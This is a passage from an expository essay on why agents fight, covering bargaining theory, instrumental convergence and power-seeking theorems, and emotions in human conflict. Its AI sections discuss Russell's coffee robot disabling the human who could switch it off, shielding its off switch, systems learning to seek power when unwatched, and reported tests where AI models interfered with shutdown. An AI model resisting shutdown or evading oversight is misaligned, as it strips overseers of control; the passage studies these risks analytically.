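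Agents with definite beliefs about their rivals may also prefer to limit the losses from a clash. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe programs that first work out the outcome of their original demands. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs accept the same better alternative, they switch to it, and otherwise they keep their demands. Under certain assumptions, each player is guaranteed at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the example with a prize of 100, the efficient outcomes are 50–50, 70–30 and 30–70, so each player would get at least 30 after a clash instead of 10.

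That could still waste 40 of the 100, because the players may disagree about which improvement to adopt. The guarantee also assumes that they can read each other's code exactly and are certain that nobody will punish a willingness to renegotiate. The last assumption is plausible, since a player loses nothing when its rival accepts an improvement for both. But a rival that expects renegotiation to make conflict less damaging may start with higher demands.

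*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* predicts that others will take part only if their participation does not encourage such demands. It also predicts that advanced AI systems will use these methods by default, but warns that they or their developers could rule the methods out by mistake. For instance, a developer might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could give that approval, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal.

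## Power-seeking without a drive for power

In most of the models so far, the two sides start out wanting the same territory or prize. Researchers in artificial intelligence have argued for years about whether an agent whose goal has nothing to do with territory or other agents would still seek power because power helps with almost any goal.

### The coffee robot

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, September 2019), AI researcher Yann LeCun and neuroscientist Tony Zador argue that people fear a machine takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Humans descend from often violent primates, among whom intelligent individuals gained rank and left more offspring. Natural selection also gave even the simplest organisms an instinct to survive. Machines never went through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose.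 Asian elephants, which are also intelligent, seem to support the point. Females live in close groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. LeCun and Zador conclude that the urge to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

The drive they describe resembles Hobbes's glory, and they are probably right that a machine need not have it. But a machine without a survival instinct could have another reason to survive. Their premise may also fail for future systems. According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think that AI that can evolve might pose risks long before it reaches human-level intelligence.

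LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the discussion that followed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with an imaginary robot that gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and the human has a 5 per cent chance of switching it off. Pressing the button raises the robot's expected reward from 0.95 to 1, so the robot presses it. It would do so however small the chance of being switched off, even though it has no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

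LeCun answered with five points. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to protect itself, so people can turn it off. Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and only someone rather incompetent would leave out a way to add new ones when it behaved badly. Even a superintelligent machine would be open to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a far more intelligent human. A second machine built only to stop the first would always win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

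LeCun also compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes, which would be deadly but which nobody would build. He thought that instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve something else, influence behaviour much less than built-in ones do. As evidence, he said that orangutans don't try to dominate each other. He argued that societies already correct people through education and corporations through laws, and that machines should be easier to correct because engineers can rewrite their objectives directly. He also said that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous, since developers trained each system in advance and it then carried out its task without regard to the objective. He accepted that nobody can foresee every effect of a fixed objective, but doubted that anyone would accidentally build an existential threat whose objective they could not change.

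Even if the robot has no reason to protect itself after delivering the coffee, it would still protect itself until then. Safeguards can work, but they have to be strong enough and cover the right actions. Suppose the robot's objective subtracts 0.1 for harming the human. Pressing the button is then worth 0.9, which is less than leaving the human alone, so the robot doesn't press it. If the chance of being switched off rises to 20 per cent, leaving the human alone is worth only 0.8, and the robot presses the button again.

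A much larger penalty would stop that. But Zador, who was arguing that killing people would rarely be a robot's best strategy, pointed out that an all-powerful robot could instead put a force field around its off switch. A robot penalized only for harming people would then get the full reward of 1. Russell replied that designers also want to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. A robot might resist new safeguards for the same reason, if it expected them to interfere with fetching the coffee.

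Training may not prevent power-seeking either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that seeking power often produces results that trainers reward. If trainers penalise this behaviour whenever they see it, they may teach a system to seek power discreetly or when nobody is watching.

LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped trying to maximise clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this showed that a company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system, while LeCun thought it showed that people correct such mistakes. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9 per cent chance of getting the objectives right, while Russell was not. By this point they were mostly arguing about engineering. LeCun had given reasons why nobody would build Russell's robot, but not why such a robot would leave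 the button alone.

### Most goals and a few common means

Russell's example illustrates instrumental convergence, the claim that some instrumental goals, such as gaining power, help achieve most final goals. Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, proposed a version of it in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known statement in 2012. Bostrom's list includes staying alive, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing technology and acquiring resources. *Instrumental Convergence*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on AI risk, compares AI systems to drivers who are going to different places but nearly all need to stop for fuel.

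Bostrom combines this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any intelligence could have more or less any final goal. If both claims are true, an observer can predict some of what an agent will do without knowing anything about its final goal.

Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The wide door lets it pick either of two outcomes, x or y, while the narrow door leads to a third outcome, z. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's preferences treats all six possible rankings of the outcomes as equally likely. The agent takes the narrow door only if z is its favourite, which is true in two of the six rankings, so the probability that it takes the wide door is 2/3.

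With nine outcomes behind the wide door, the probability rises to 9/10. If z stands for being switched off, nine agents in ten will avoid it, even though none of them places any special value on survival.

### A theorem about optimal agents

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version of this result. It uses a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. The agent's actions determine the next state, sometimes with an element of chance. As before, d is the discount factor.

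They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve its goals from there, taken over many possible reward functions:

power(s) = (1 − d)/d × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V(s) is the most the agent can collect from s onwards. Subtracting R(s) leaves out a reward the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per period. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A permanent shutdown then has a power of 1/2, because the agent gets the same random reward forever and that reward is 1/2 on average. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random rewards.

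The proof works by swapping rewards between states. The table does this for the two doors by exchanging x and z in every ranking.

| Ranking, best first | Door | Ranking after the swap | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | Wide | z, y, x | Narrow |
| x, z, y | Wide | z, x, y | Narrow |
| y, x, z | Wide | y, z, x | Wide |
| y, z, x | Wide | y, x, z | Wide |
| z, x, y | Narrow | x, z, y | Wide |
| z, y, x | Narrow | x, y, z | Wide |

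The swap turns every ranking that favours the narrow door into one that favours the wide door, so the narrow door can never have a majority. The two rankings with y on top favour the wide door both before and after the swap, so more rankings favour the wide door than the narrow one.

Turner and colleagues show that the same reasoning works whenever the options that follow one action contain a relabelled copy of the options that follow another, and the agent can reach those options only through these two actions. For any initial rewards and any discount factor, at least half of the rearrangements of those rewards that favour one action over the other favour the one with more options.

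A related theorem shows that agents that care only about their long-run average reward tend to head for parts of the environment with more places to settle. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, so avoiding it is best under most reward functions. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it best to stay away from the ghosts, although few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

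The theorems assume that the agent always follows the best possible policy and can see everything relevant about its situation. Turner and colleagues point out that trained systems are rarely optimal and that agents in most real tasks lack some of this information. They state that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. "Most" is also defined by counting every rearrangement of the rewards equally, whereas designers usually try to choose good ones.

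More power is not always worth a detour. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can go to a junction that leads to two outcomes, or to a crossroads that leads to a third outcome and also to the junction. The crossroads has more power, 3/4 against 2/3, but going through it wastes time unless the third outcome is the best, so only a third of agents go there.

### Different kinds of power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) models agents that face a series of choices and chance events and care only about the final outcome, rather than adding up rewards over time. At each point, an agent can bring about certain lotteries, each of which assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes. An agent has more power when it can choose from a larger range of lotteries.

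The observer again knows almost nothing about the agent's goals. Tarsney assumes only that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes, that any utility function is possible, and that the observer has no reason to expect the agent to prefer one outcome to another. A kind of power is weakly convergent if such an agent is always at least as likely to choose the more powerful of two positions as the less powerful one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the more powerful position, and absolutely convergent if the agent is practically certain to choose it. The table shows the strongest grade of convergence that Tarsney proves for each of four kinds of power.

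| Position A has more power than position B if A's lotteries | Grade |
|---|---|
| Include all of B's and some others | Strict |
| Extend beyond B's in every direction | Absolute |
| Include a relabelled copy of B's and some others | Weak |
| Extend beyond a relabelled copy of B's in every direction | Strict |

Money or computing power could give an agent the absolute kind of power. Suppose an agent can aim for any of three outcomes, with a 60 per cent chance of getting the one it aims for and a 20 per cent chance of getting each of the others. If more computing power raised its chance of success to 80 per cent and cut the other chances to 10 per cent each, any agent that cared which outcome it got would want the extra computing power.

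Staying alive gives an agent the kind of power in the top row, provided that doing nothing would lead to the same outcome as if the agent were gone. Free information never reduces an agent's power, because the agent can always ignore it.

Real choices seldom fit these definitions, because most options make some things possible and rule out others. Tarsney proves that no measure can rank every pair of positions by power and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Suppose an agent faces a lottery with ten outcomes and can have one of two abilities. The first lets it remove one outcome, which leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's chance to 25 per cent, which leaves each of the others with about 8 per cent. The table shows the expected utility for two agents that value each outcome at either 0 or 1.

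| Agent | Removing an outcome | Boosting an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Likes nine of the ten outcomes | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Likes only one | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best outcome. Predicting which ability an agent will choose requires some knowledge of its goals.

This difficulty matters less when an agent could gain nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would do at least as well as in any other position, whatever it wanted. Being able to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would be almost as attractive.

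The two doors suggest how much risk an agent might take to have more options. Suppose the utility of each outcome is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and trying the wide door carries a risk of failure, which is worth 0. With two outcomes behind the wide door, the probability that the agent tries it is 2/3 multiplied by the chance of success. A 25 per cent risk of failure lowers this probability to one half. With 99 outcomes behind the door, the risk must be about 49 per cent to lower it that far.

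Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be most predictive for AI systems that have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. It may predict little about systems in a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is dangerous and can mean giving up other good things, such as a quiet private life.

### Useful to have but not worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts that power would often be useful but argues that an agent may still have no reason to pursue it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many things, but becoming one would take more time than the money is worth. An agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop to gather resources. One might reply that a superintelligent agent would gain power easily. Gallow answers that this already assumes something about the agent's desires, because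 a drawback is something the agent does not want.

Gallow also considers agents with random desires. In a single decision with no later choices, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. This is a weak test of instrumental convergence, because power is useful mainly for later choices. In decisions with several stages, Gallow finds that these agents tend to keep more choices open, much as in the example of the two doors. They also tend to choose acts with more predictable results and, in many cases, to preserve their present desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Both claims can be true, since an agent may tend to do something that rationality does not require.

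An agent can tend to keep its choices open without tending to survive. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. If the game can last ten rounds, there are eleven possible plans, and ten of them begin with pulling the trigger, so other things being equal, an agent with random desires will probably pull it.

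The example depends on letting the agent care about anything, including how many times it plays, and on treating death as just another outcome. An agent with a task to finish would normally take the safe option. But that claim assumes something about the agent's goals, and Gallow thinks the argument for convergence cannot avoid such assumptions. Tarsney's result about survival also assumes something about goals, namely that the agent does not care about the difference between being dead and being alive but idle. An agent that did care could not get everything that death would bring by doing nothing.

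### How much power an agent would seek

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help agents with many different goals.
- Many agents would be likely to pursue it.
- Many agents would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

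Thorstad hopes to receive a salary every month, since money would help with many goals. But Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Very few people would want to rule the world. Showing that AI systems would find power useful therefore does not show that they would sacrifice everything else to get it.

One of Thorstad's three objections to the theorem about optimal agents is that it deals mainly with avoiding shutdown, while the argument for catastrophe requires agents that would disempower humanity. An agent with more power in the theorem's sense is just in a better position to achieve its goals, which could include helping people or saving whales.

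Another objection is that the theorem depends on how one counts outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Designers could then make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because an agent would see little difference between dreams, it is hard to see why counting states should tell us much about shutdown either. In the two-door example, if the observer describes z as five separate outcomes, the probability that the agent takes the narrow door rises from 1/3 to 5/7.

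Finally, an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers gives a possible set of values, but this does not mean Thorstad could easily have ended up with them. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but does not make Thorstad any more likely to commit a crime.

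These objections seem strong against treating the theorem as an estimate of how real AI systems will behave, but they do not affect Russell's robot, whose goal is known and whose best action follows from it. They also leave open what goals developers will give AI systems. Thorstad is fairly optimistic about this, partly because language models understand a good deal about morality. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise the problem when someone pointed it out, but it is weaker evidence about what a system would do when working alone.

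In tests during 2025 and 2026, some AI models interfered with attempts to shut them down, though their behaviour depended a good deal on their instructions. Tarsney remarks that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. This is a good reason to study the risk, but not a reason to treat 50 per cent as an estimate of it.

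### From wanting power to fighting for it

An agent can seek power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want the same toppings, but each is so meek that they would go along with any other suggestion. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Agents have reason to compete for power when they want different things and will not give way. Turner and colleagues suspect that very patient optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power means disempowering someone else.

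Even rivals need not try to destroy each other. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that a state can seek power without wiping out all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about people in other countries. Rivals may also hold back because fighting would harm them too. Zador argued similarly that the coffee robot would risk retaliation if it attacked people.

Suppose Russell's robot values fetching the coffee at 1. If it waits, the human has a 5 per cent chance of switching it off before the coffee arrives, so waiting is worth 0.95. Trying to disable the human is worth 0.98, because the human might fight back, so the robot attacks. If the human could bind itself to leave the switch alone until the coffee arrived, waiting would be worth 1 and the robot would prefer peace. The human would presumably prefer it too, and could turn the robot off afterwards, as LeCun said. They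 fight only if something prevents this deal, such as the human having no way to make the promise credible. If the risk of the human fighting back reduced the value of attacking by more than 0.05, the robot would wait even without a promise.

Seeking power can therefore create a conflict of interest, and it gives agents a reason to arm against each other, which wastes resources even in peacetime. But they will fight only if something prevents a deal that both sides would prefer to fighting.

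A peaceful deal may still leave the weaker side with very little. In Fearon's model, suppose an AI system has a 99 per cent chance of winning a war over everything that people and the system both want, and would lose the equivalent of 1 per cent of the total by fighting. It will therefore accept no less than 98 per cent. People could avoid a war by handing that over, but they would lose almost all their power.

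## How emotions cause and prevent conflict

Many of the agents in the models so far fight even though they have no emotions. In a dispute between people, emotions can change what they want, what they believe or what others expect them to do. Some of these changes start fights and others prevent them.

### Honour and anger as goals

Someone who sees honour in fighting gets something from a war that no treaty can offer. Suppose the two people in Fearon's $100 example each value the honour of having fought at $15. A fight costs each of them $20, but the honour offsets $15 of that, so each now values fighting at $45 instead of $30. They can settle only if each gets between $45 and $55. If the honour were worth more than $20 to each, they could not settle.

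Emotion may have helped cause the 1982 war over the Falkland Islands, which Argentina had seized from Britain. The economist Robert Frank pointed out that Britain could have given every islander a Scottish castle and a pension for life with the money it spent retaking the islands. Pinker (1997), in *How the Mind Works*, adds that Britain had no empire left for the war to protect, yet most Britons were proud of having fought.

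A taste for honour may stay the same throughout a dispute, but anger depends on what the other side does. According to Critoph, Jack Hirshleifer called stable feelings such as benevolence and malevolence "affections", and reactions to other people's actions, such as anger and gratitude, "passions". Critoph also describes a model by Pierpaolo Battigalli and colleagues in which people become frustrated when they get less than they expected, then turn hostile towards whoever they blame.

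Expectations can therefore determine whether a deal is possible. In the $100 example, suppose anyone offered less than they expected would get satisfaction from fighting worth half the shortfall.

| What each person expected | Smallest share each will accept | Width of the bargaining range |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | $30.00 | $40.00 |
| $50 | $36.67 | $26.67 |
| $70 | $43.33 | $13.33 |
| $90 | $50.00 | $0.00 |

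Two people who each expect to get almost everything have no room for a deal, even if they weren't hostile before the talks. If both expect little, they have as much room for a deal as two people who never get angry.

Feelings can also make fighting less attractive. Critoph imagines two gold prospectors, Barry and Kim, who have agreed to share whatever they find. Barry is large and hates fighting, while Kim is small and hot-tempered. Suppose they find gold worth $100, Barry has an 80 per cent chance of winning a fight, and a fight would cost each of them $20 in injuries. If fighting would also distress Barry as much as losing $40, he values a fight at only $20 and will accept any larger share. Without the distress, he would insist on at least $60. Barry's dislike of fighting makes a peaceful deal easier to find, but it also lets Kim bargain for a larger share.

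### Moods and hawkish biases

The historian Blainey traced most wars to disagreements about relative strength, and thought that moods with little basis in fact influence how leaders judge their chances. Unlike rational agents, two governments in an optimistic mood may disagree even after sharing everything they know.

People can be mildly optimistic about winning a fight and still settle. If each person in the $100 example thinks they have a 60 per cent chance of winning, each values the fight at $40, so both still prefer an even split. The range of splits both would accept closes only when each puts the chance at 70 per cent. Pessimism widens that range, because if each expected to win only 40 per cent of the time, each would accept as little as $20.

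Kahneman and Renshon (2009), in *Hawkish Biases*, argue that most of the common errors psychologists have listed favour suspicion and aggression. Overconfidence is the best-known example. In one survey, 94 per cent of university professors rated themselves better teachers than the average at their institution. In a wargame experiment, players who attacked without provocation were especially likely to be overconfident, though the result was statistically significant only for men.

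People also tend to attribute others' actions to their character and overlook their circumstances. In one experiment, participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed what the writers thought. The essays strongly influenced their guesses even when they knew that the writers had not chosen which side to argue. A government that makes this error will treat a rival's attack as proof of hostility and a rival's concession as forced, so nothing the rival does can improve its reputation.

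People may assume that their own good intentions are obvious. When American-led forces advanced towards the Yalu River during the Korean War, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson believed that China could not see them as a threat. China, which had already warned that it would intervene, sent almost 800,000 troops.

Other biases affect what people want more than what they believe. Losses usually matter more to people than equal gains, which makes concessions hard to trade. Suppose two countries are negotiating missile cuts, and each minds losing one of its own missiles as much as it values the removal of two of its rival's. Each will insist that the other scrap at least two missiles for every one it gives up, so they cannot agree. People also take unusual risks to avoid a certain loss. Most would rather face a 90 per cent chance of losing $1,000 than lose $900 for sure, and Kahneman and Renshon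 think the same preference makes leaders more likely to keep fighting wars they are losing.

Their last historical example is Israel's debate in the 1970s over returning the Sinai Peninsula to Egypt. Israeli hawks stressed how useful the land would be in another war. If giving it up had doubled Israel's chance of losing such a war from 10 to 20 per cent, but cut the chance of the war happening from 50 to 10 per cent, the overall chance of a lost war would have fallen from 5 to 2 per cent. Kahneman and Renshon argue that hawks concentrated on the higher risk of losing a war and neglected the lower risk of having one.

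The evidence that psychological biases generally favour war is indirect. Most of the biases were identified in experiments unrelated to conflict, and Kahneman and Renshon accept that they cannot prove a bias caused any particular decision. They also admit that European politicians in the 1930s should have thought worse of Hitler's character. Opinio Juris' *Why Hawks (Almost Always) Win* (2007) reports the journalist Matthew Continetti's reply that doves show the same biases just as often. Doves can be overconfident about peace talks, but we would need historical evidence, not just a list of biases, to know whether that error causes as many wars as overconfidence about battle.

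Few of these hawkish biases require emotion, though some people have them partly because of it. For instance, attachment makes it harder for people to give things up. A calm planner could still overrate an army or misread a rival, so agents without feelings could have these biases too.

### Anger and guilt as commitments

Emotions can also work in an agent's favour by making threats credible. Schelling observed that a man who threatens to stab himself unless you give him $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. A calm man would have no reason to carry out the threat. A driver playing chicken can show that he won't swerve by throwing out the steering wheel, but someone in a rage may be credible without any such preparation.

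Hirshleifer argued in 1987 that emotions guarantee threats and promises. Frank developed the idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). According to Reed and DeScioli's *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (2017), Frank's book proposed that natural selection shaped passions such as love and rage to serve as commitment devices.

Suppose a farmer has a sheep worth $50. Punishing a thief would cost the farmer $80 in time and danger and the thief $100, and would not bring the sheep back. A calculating farmer who will never meet the thief again is better off not punishing the theft. A vengeful farmer punishes it anyway, because anger makes revenge feel worth $90.

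| | Calculating farmer | Vengeful farmer |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a theft | Does nothing | Punishes the thief |
| Thief's payoff from stealing | $50 | −$50 |
| What the thief does | Steals the sheep | Leaves it alone |
| Farmer's loss | $50 | $0 |

A vengeful farmer never has to spend the $80 on revenge if thieves know he is vengeful. If thieves cannot tell which farmers are vengeful, they will steal whenever fewer than half are. For example, if 40 per cent are vengeful, every farmer loses a sheep and the vengeful ones also spend $80 each on revenge. Thieves steal from no one if the share is 60 per cent, so calculating farmers are protected too, at no cost.

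Vengeful people therefore have good reason to make their vengefulness known. Pinker thinks this explains honour, which he describes as a desire to publicly avenge even minor insults. This desire is especially strong where the law does not reach, for example among remote herders and street gangs.

Guilt can make promises credible in a similar way. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* retells Frank's example of two friends considering opening a restaurant. One would cook and the other would keep the books, and each could easily cheat the other. Suppose each now earns $40,000 in a job and would earn $60,000 in an honest partnership. If only one cheated, the cheater would get $90,000 and the other $10,000. If both cheated, each would get $30,000. Two calculating friends expect to be cheated and keep their jobs. If cheating would make each feel guilt worse than losing $30,000, both stay honest and each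 earns $20,000 more than in their old job.

Someone prone to guilt still has to choose a partner carefully. With these numbers, joining a stranger is worthwhile only if the stranger is at least 60 per cent likely to be honest. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) describes guilt and anger as constraints on calculation, since guilt stops people from cheating when they would gain by it, and anger makes them punish cheats even when they would not gain from doing so. In *The Strategic Role of the Emotions*, Frank (1993) hoped the theory would bring rational choice theorists closer to sociologists who found the rational choice view of people too narrow.

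Making a threat may produce some of the anger that makes it believable. *Credible Threats* (2025) proposes a theory in which spoken threats interact with beliefs and emotions, and can strongly affect behaviour where standard theory predicts no effect. In the $100 example, this could happen if a person who demands $70 comes to expect it, and is then angry enough at an offer of $40 to fight rather than take it.

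### Feuds

Vengeance protects a farmer from thieves, but when two vengeful families are neighbours, a mistake by either can start a feud. Suppose a boy brings home a neighbour's sheep, thinking it is one of his own. The neighbours punish his family, which costs them $80 and his family $100. His family sees this as an unprovoked attack and takes revenge, again at a cost of $80 to the avengers and $100 to the victims. Ten acts of revenge cost the two families $1,800 in total, over a sheep worth $50. Even if the avengers get $90 worth of satisfaction from each act, the families end up $900 worse off, so the feud is a costly conflict by their own standards.

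If neither family ever forgives, the feud never ends. If each act of revenge instead leads to another nine times out of ten, a feud lasts ten acts on average and costs each family about $900. A family that thieves know to be harmless might lose a $50 sheep every year, so vengefulness is better only if mistakes start a feud less than once every 18 years. If each act leads to another only half the time, a feud costs each family about $180, and vengefulness is better even if a mistake happens every four years. But if the families punished fewer than half of all thefts, thieves would start stealing from them.

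The feud does not depend on the families' anger. Two programs that had committed to avenging every injury would start the same feud after the same mistake.

### Faked anger, mistakes and other ways to commit

A person who could fake rage would frighten thieves without having to take revenge. If enough people did this, nobody would take an angry face seriously. Pinker answers that real emotions are hard to fake because they involve muscles and reactions that people cannot easily control, such as blushing and trembling. He suggests that evolution tied feelings to the body for this reason, and that someone who always kept a straight face would seem to be hiding something, but he says the theory is unproven. In an experiment by Reed and DeScioli, an angry face made a doubtful threat more effective, but the face belonged to a trained actress, so at least some people can apparently fake a convincing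 expression.

Anger can also backfire. If the farmer catches the right person only 40 per cent of the time, a thief can expect to gain $10 by stealing, so the farmer loses the sheep and spends $80 on revenge as well. An enemy could start a fight between two vengeful families just by putting one family's sheep in the other's field. People still want revenge even where there are police and courts. Pinker mentions people who spend large amounts of money on lawsuits over small amounts.

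In *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, Ross and Dumouchel (2004) reject the game-theoretic model behind Frank's theory and ask how much of the theory survives without it. One difficulty is that strong enough guilt turns the prisoner's dilemma into a different game, so it is unclear whether "commitment" adds anything to the claim that guilt changes what people want.

A calculating farmer may also have reason to punish a thief, as the vengeful farmer does. If he expects to lose a sheep every year, and punishing one thief would deter all the others, spending $80 now saves $50 in every later year. That is worthwhile if he values next year's money at 62 per cent or more of this year's. Calculating agents can also use contracts. Pinker describes a car buyer who makes an enforceable $5,000 bet that he won't pay more than $16,000, so the dealer has to accept that price or lose the sale. Shame about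 breaking a public promise would have the same effect, but the bet works even if the buyer feels none.

These substitutes for emotional commitments work only when people expect future dealings they value or when someone can enforce a contract. Emotional commitments probably mattered most to people who had neither. Calculated punishment has an advantage over anger, because someone who punishes only to deter can stop once punishment no longer deters anyone.

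### How hostility to outsiders could evolve

Anger at a thief can protect the person who feels it. Hostility to all outsiders is harder to explain, because it cuts people off from trade and may get them killed. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) argues that this hostility could have evolved together with altruism towards one's own group.

Their simulation has 20 groups of 26 agents. An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which the whole group shares, so the altruist gets back less than a tenth of what it gave up. Tolerant agents gain from peaceful dealings with other groups, while parochial agents, who are hostile to outsiders, do not. Tolerant, selfish agents therefore tend to leave the most offspring within any group. Only parochial altruists will fight, because only they are both hostile enough and willing to risk death for the group.

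Two groups are more likely to be hostile if they have many parochial members, and a hostile meeting is more likely to become a war if one group has a much larger share of fighters. In Choi and Bowles's (2007) *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, all the agents start out tolerant and selfish. If fighters later make up 50 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another, a hostile meeting between them leads to war 20 per cent of the time. The stronger group wins 60 per cent of these wars, and the rest are draws. In every war, 14 per cent of the fighters on both sides die. If the stronger group wins, half of the losing group's survivors die too, and the winners' offspring take their places.

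In the simulated population, neither parochialism nor altruism does well alone. Parochial agents who are not altruists miss out on trade and never fight, and tolerant altruists lose out by helping others. But when agents have both traits, groups with many fighters can replace groups with few. The population spends most of its time in one of two conditions.

| | Peaceful condition | Warlike condition |
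|---|---|---|
| Agents who are parochial altruists | 4% | About 67% |
| Meetings between groups that are hostile | 24% | About 75% |

In the warlike condition, 3.6 per cent of the population die in war each generation, less than a third of an estimate for early human societies. The population can switch from peace to war in under 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. An individual fighter would still usually leave more offspring by becoming tolerant or selfish. The fighting trait survives because the benefits of victory go mostly to groups full of fighters.

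Spite towards outsiders can spread in the same way. In an experiment in Papua New Guinea, people could pay to punish someone who had been ungenerous, and they punished more severely when an outsider had mistreated a member of their own group. Each $1 they spent cost the target $3, so punishing an outsider left their group $2 richer relative to the outsider's group, which would be an advantage if the two groups later fought.

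Choi and Bowles say that nobody has found genes like those in their model, and that teaching and experience can redirect or override hostility to outsiders. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) report in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* that most scholars now consider the model implausible as an account of genetic evolution. The model may still describe how attitudes change within a lifetime or over a few generations.

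Böhm and colleagues tested this second reading on several groups, including 193 fans of two rival German football clubs, Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04. Fans could give money to a pool that helped supporters of their own club and took money from supporters of the other. Those who were more generous to fellow supporters gave more, as did those who favoured their own side more strongly over the rival, which fits the model. But across all five studies, only about 14 per cent of the measurements showed a parochial altruist, someone who was generous and mildly biased towards their own group, while 43 per cent showed someone who was generous and treated both groups alike. People's hostility also varied from one outside group to another, which the model does not allow for.

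### Which wars count as irrational

Jackson and Morelli argue that many conflicts blamed on religion or hatred also have ordinary strategic causes. The crusaders shared a religious cause, but they divided the land they conquered into small principalities and went on fighting each other in Europe. In the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648), some leaders used religion to justify a struggle for power, and many attempts at a settlement failed because nobody could enforce an agreement. Hitler did want racial domination, but Jackson and Morelli think the 1938 Munich Agreement would have failed anyway, because he could not credibly promise to keep it.

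They still leave some room for irrationality. A leader who chooses to fight for a religious goal can be rational, even if the goal makes compromise impossible. But a leader who sincerely believes he is only carrying out God's orders does not see himself as making a choice, so offering him better terms is pointless.

The two leaders may look alike in practice, but calling both rational because each got what he wanted would make the word meaningless. Jackson and Morelli warn against this, though they concede that their distinction is partly semantic.

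Leaders with strategic aims and leaders driven by emotion should respond differently to offers. A leader who wants territory should accept a secure settlement that gives him enough of it, and should become less willing to fight as war gets more expensive. An enraged leader may accept an offer he had refused because he has calmed down. The treaties that ended the Thirty Years' War fit the strategic account fairly well. They had Catholics and Protestants living side by side in some territories, which leaders who cared only about destroying the other faith would not have accepted. But thirty years of fighting may also have changed what those leaders wanted.

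Critoph warns that a theory of conflict may become impossible to refute if researchers can adjust its psychological assumptions to fit any behaviour. For example, anyone can explain a war after the event by saying that both sides were angry enough to fight. To test that explanation, researchers need evidence of the anger other than the war itself.

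## Experiments with emotional and unemotional players

Laboratory games can supply some of that evidence, because researchers can fix the stakes, measure players' brain activity and see which deals fail. They can also compare people with simulated agents that have no feelings.

### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, one player (the proposer) receives some money and offers part of it to another (the responder). If the responder accepts, each keeps their share. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything.

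According to *A review of neuroeconomic gameplay in psychiatric disorders*, proposers usually offer 30 to 50 per cent, however large the sum, and responders tend to refuse offers below about 30 per cent. A responder who wants only money should instead accept even €1 out of €10, since the alternative is nothing, and a proposer who expects this should offer as little as possible.

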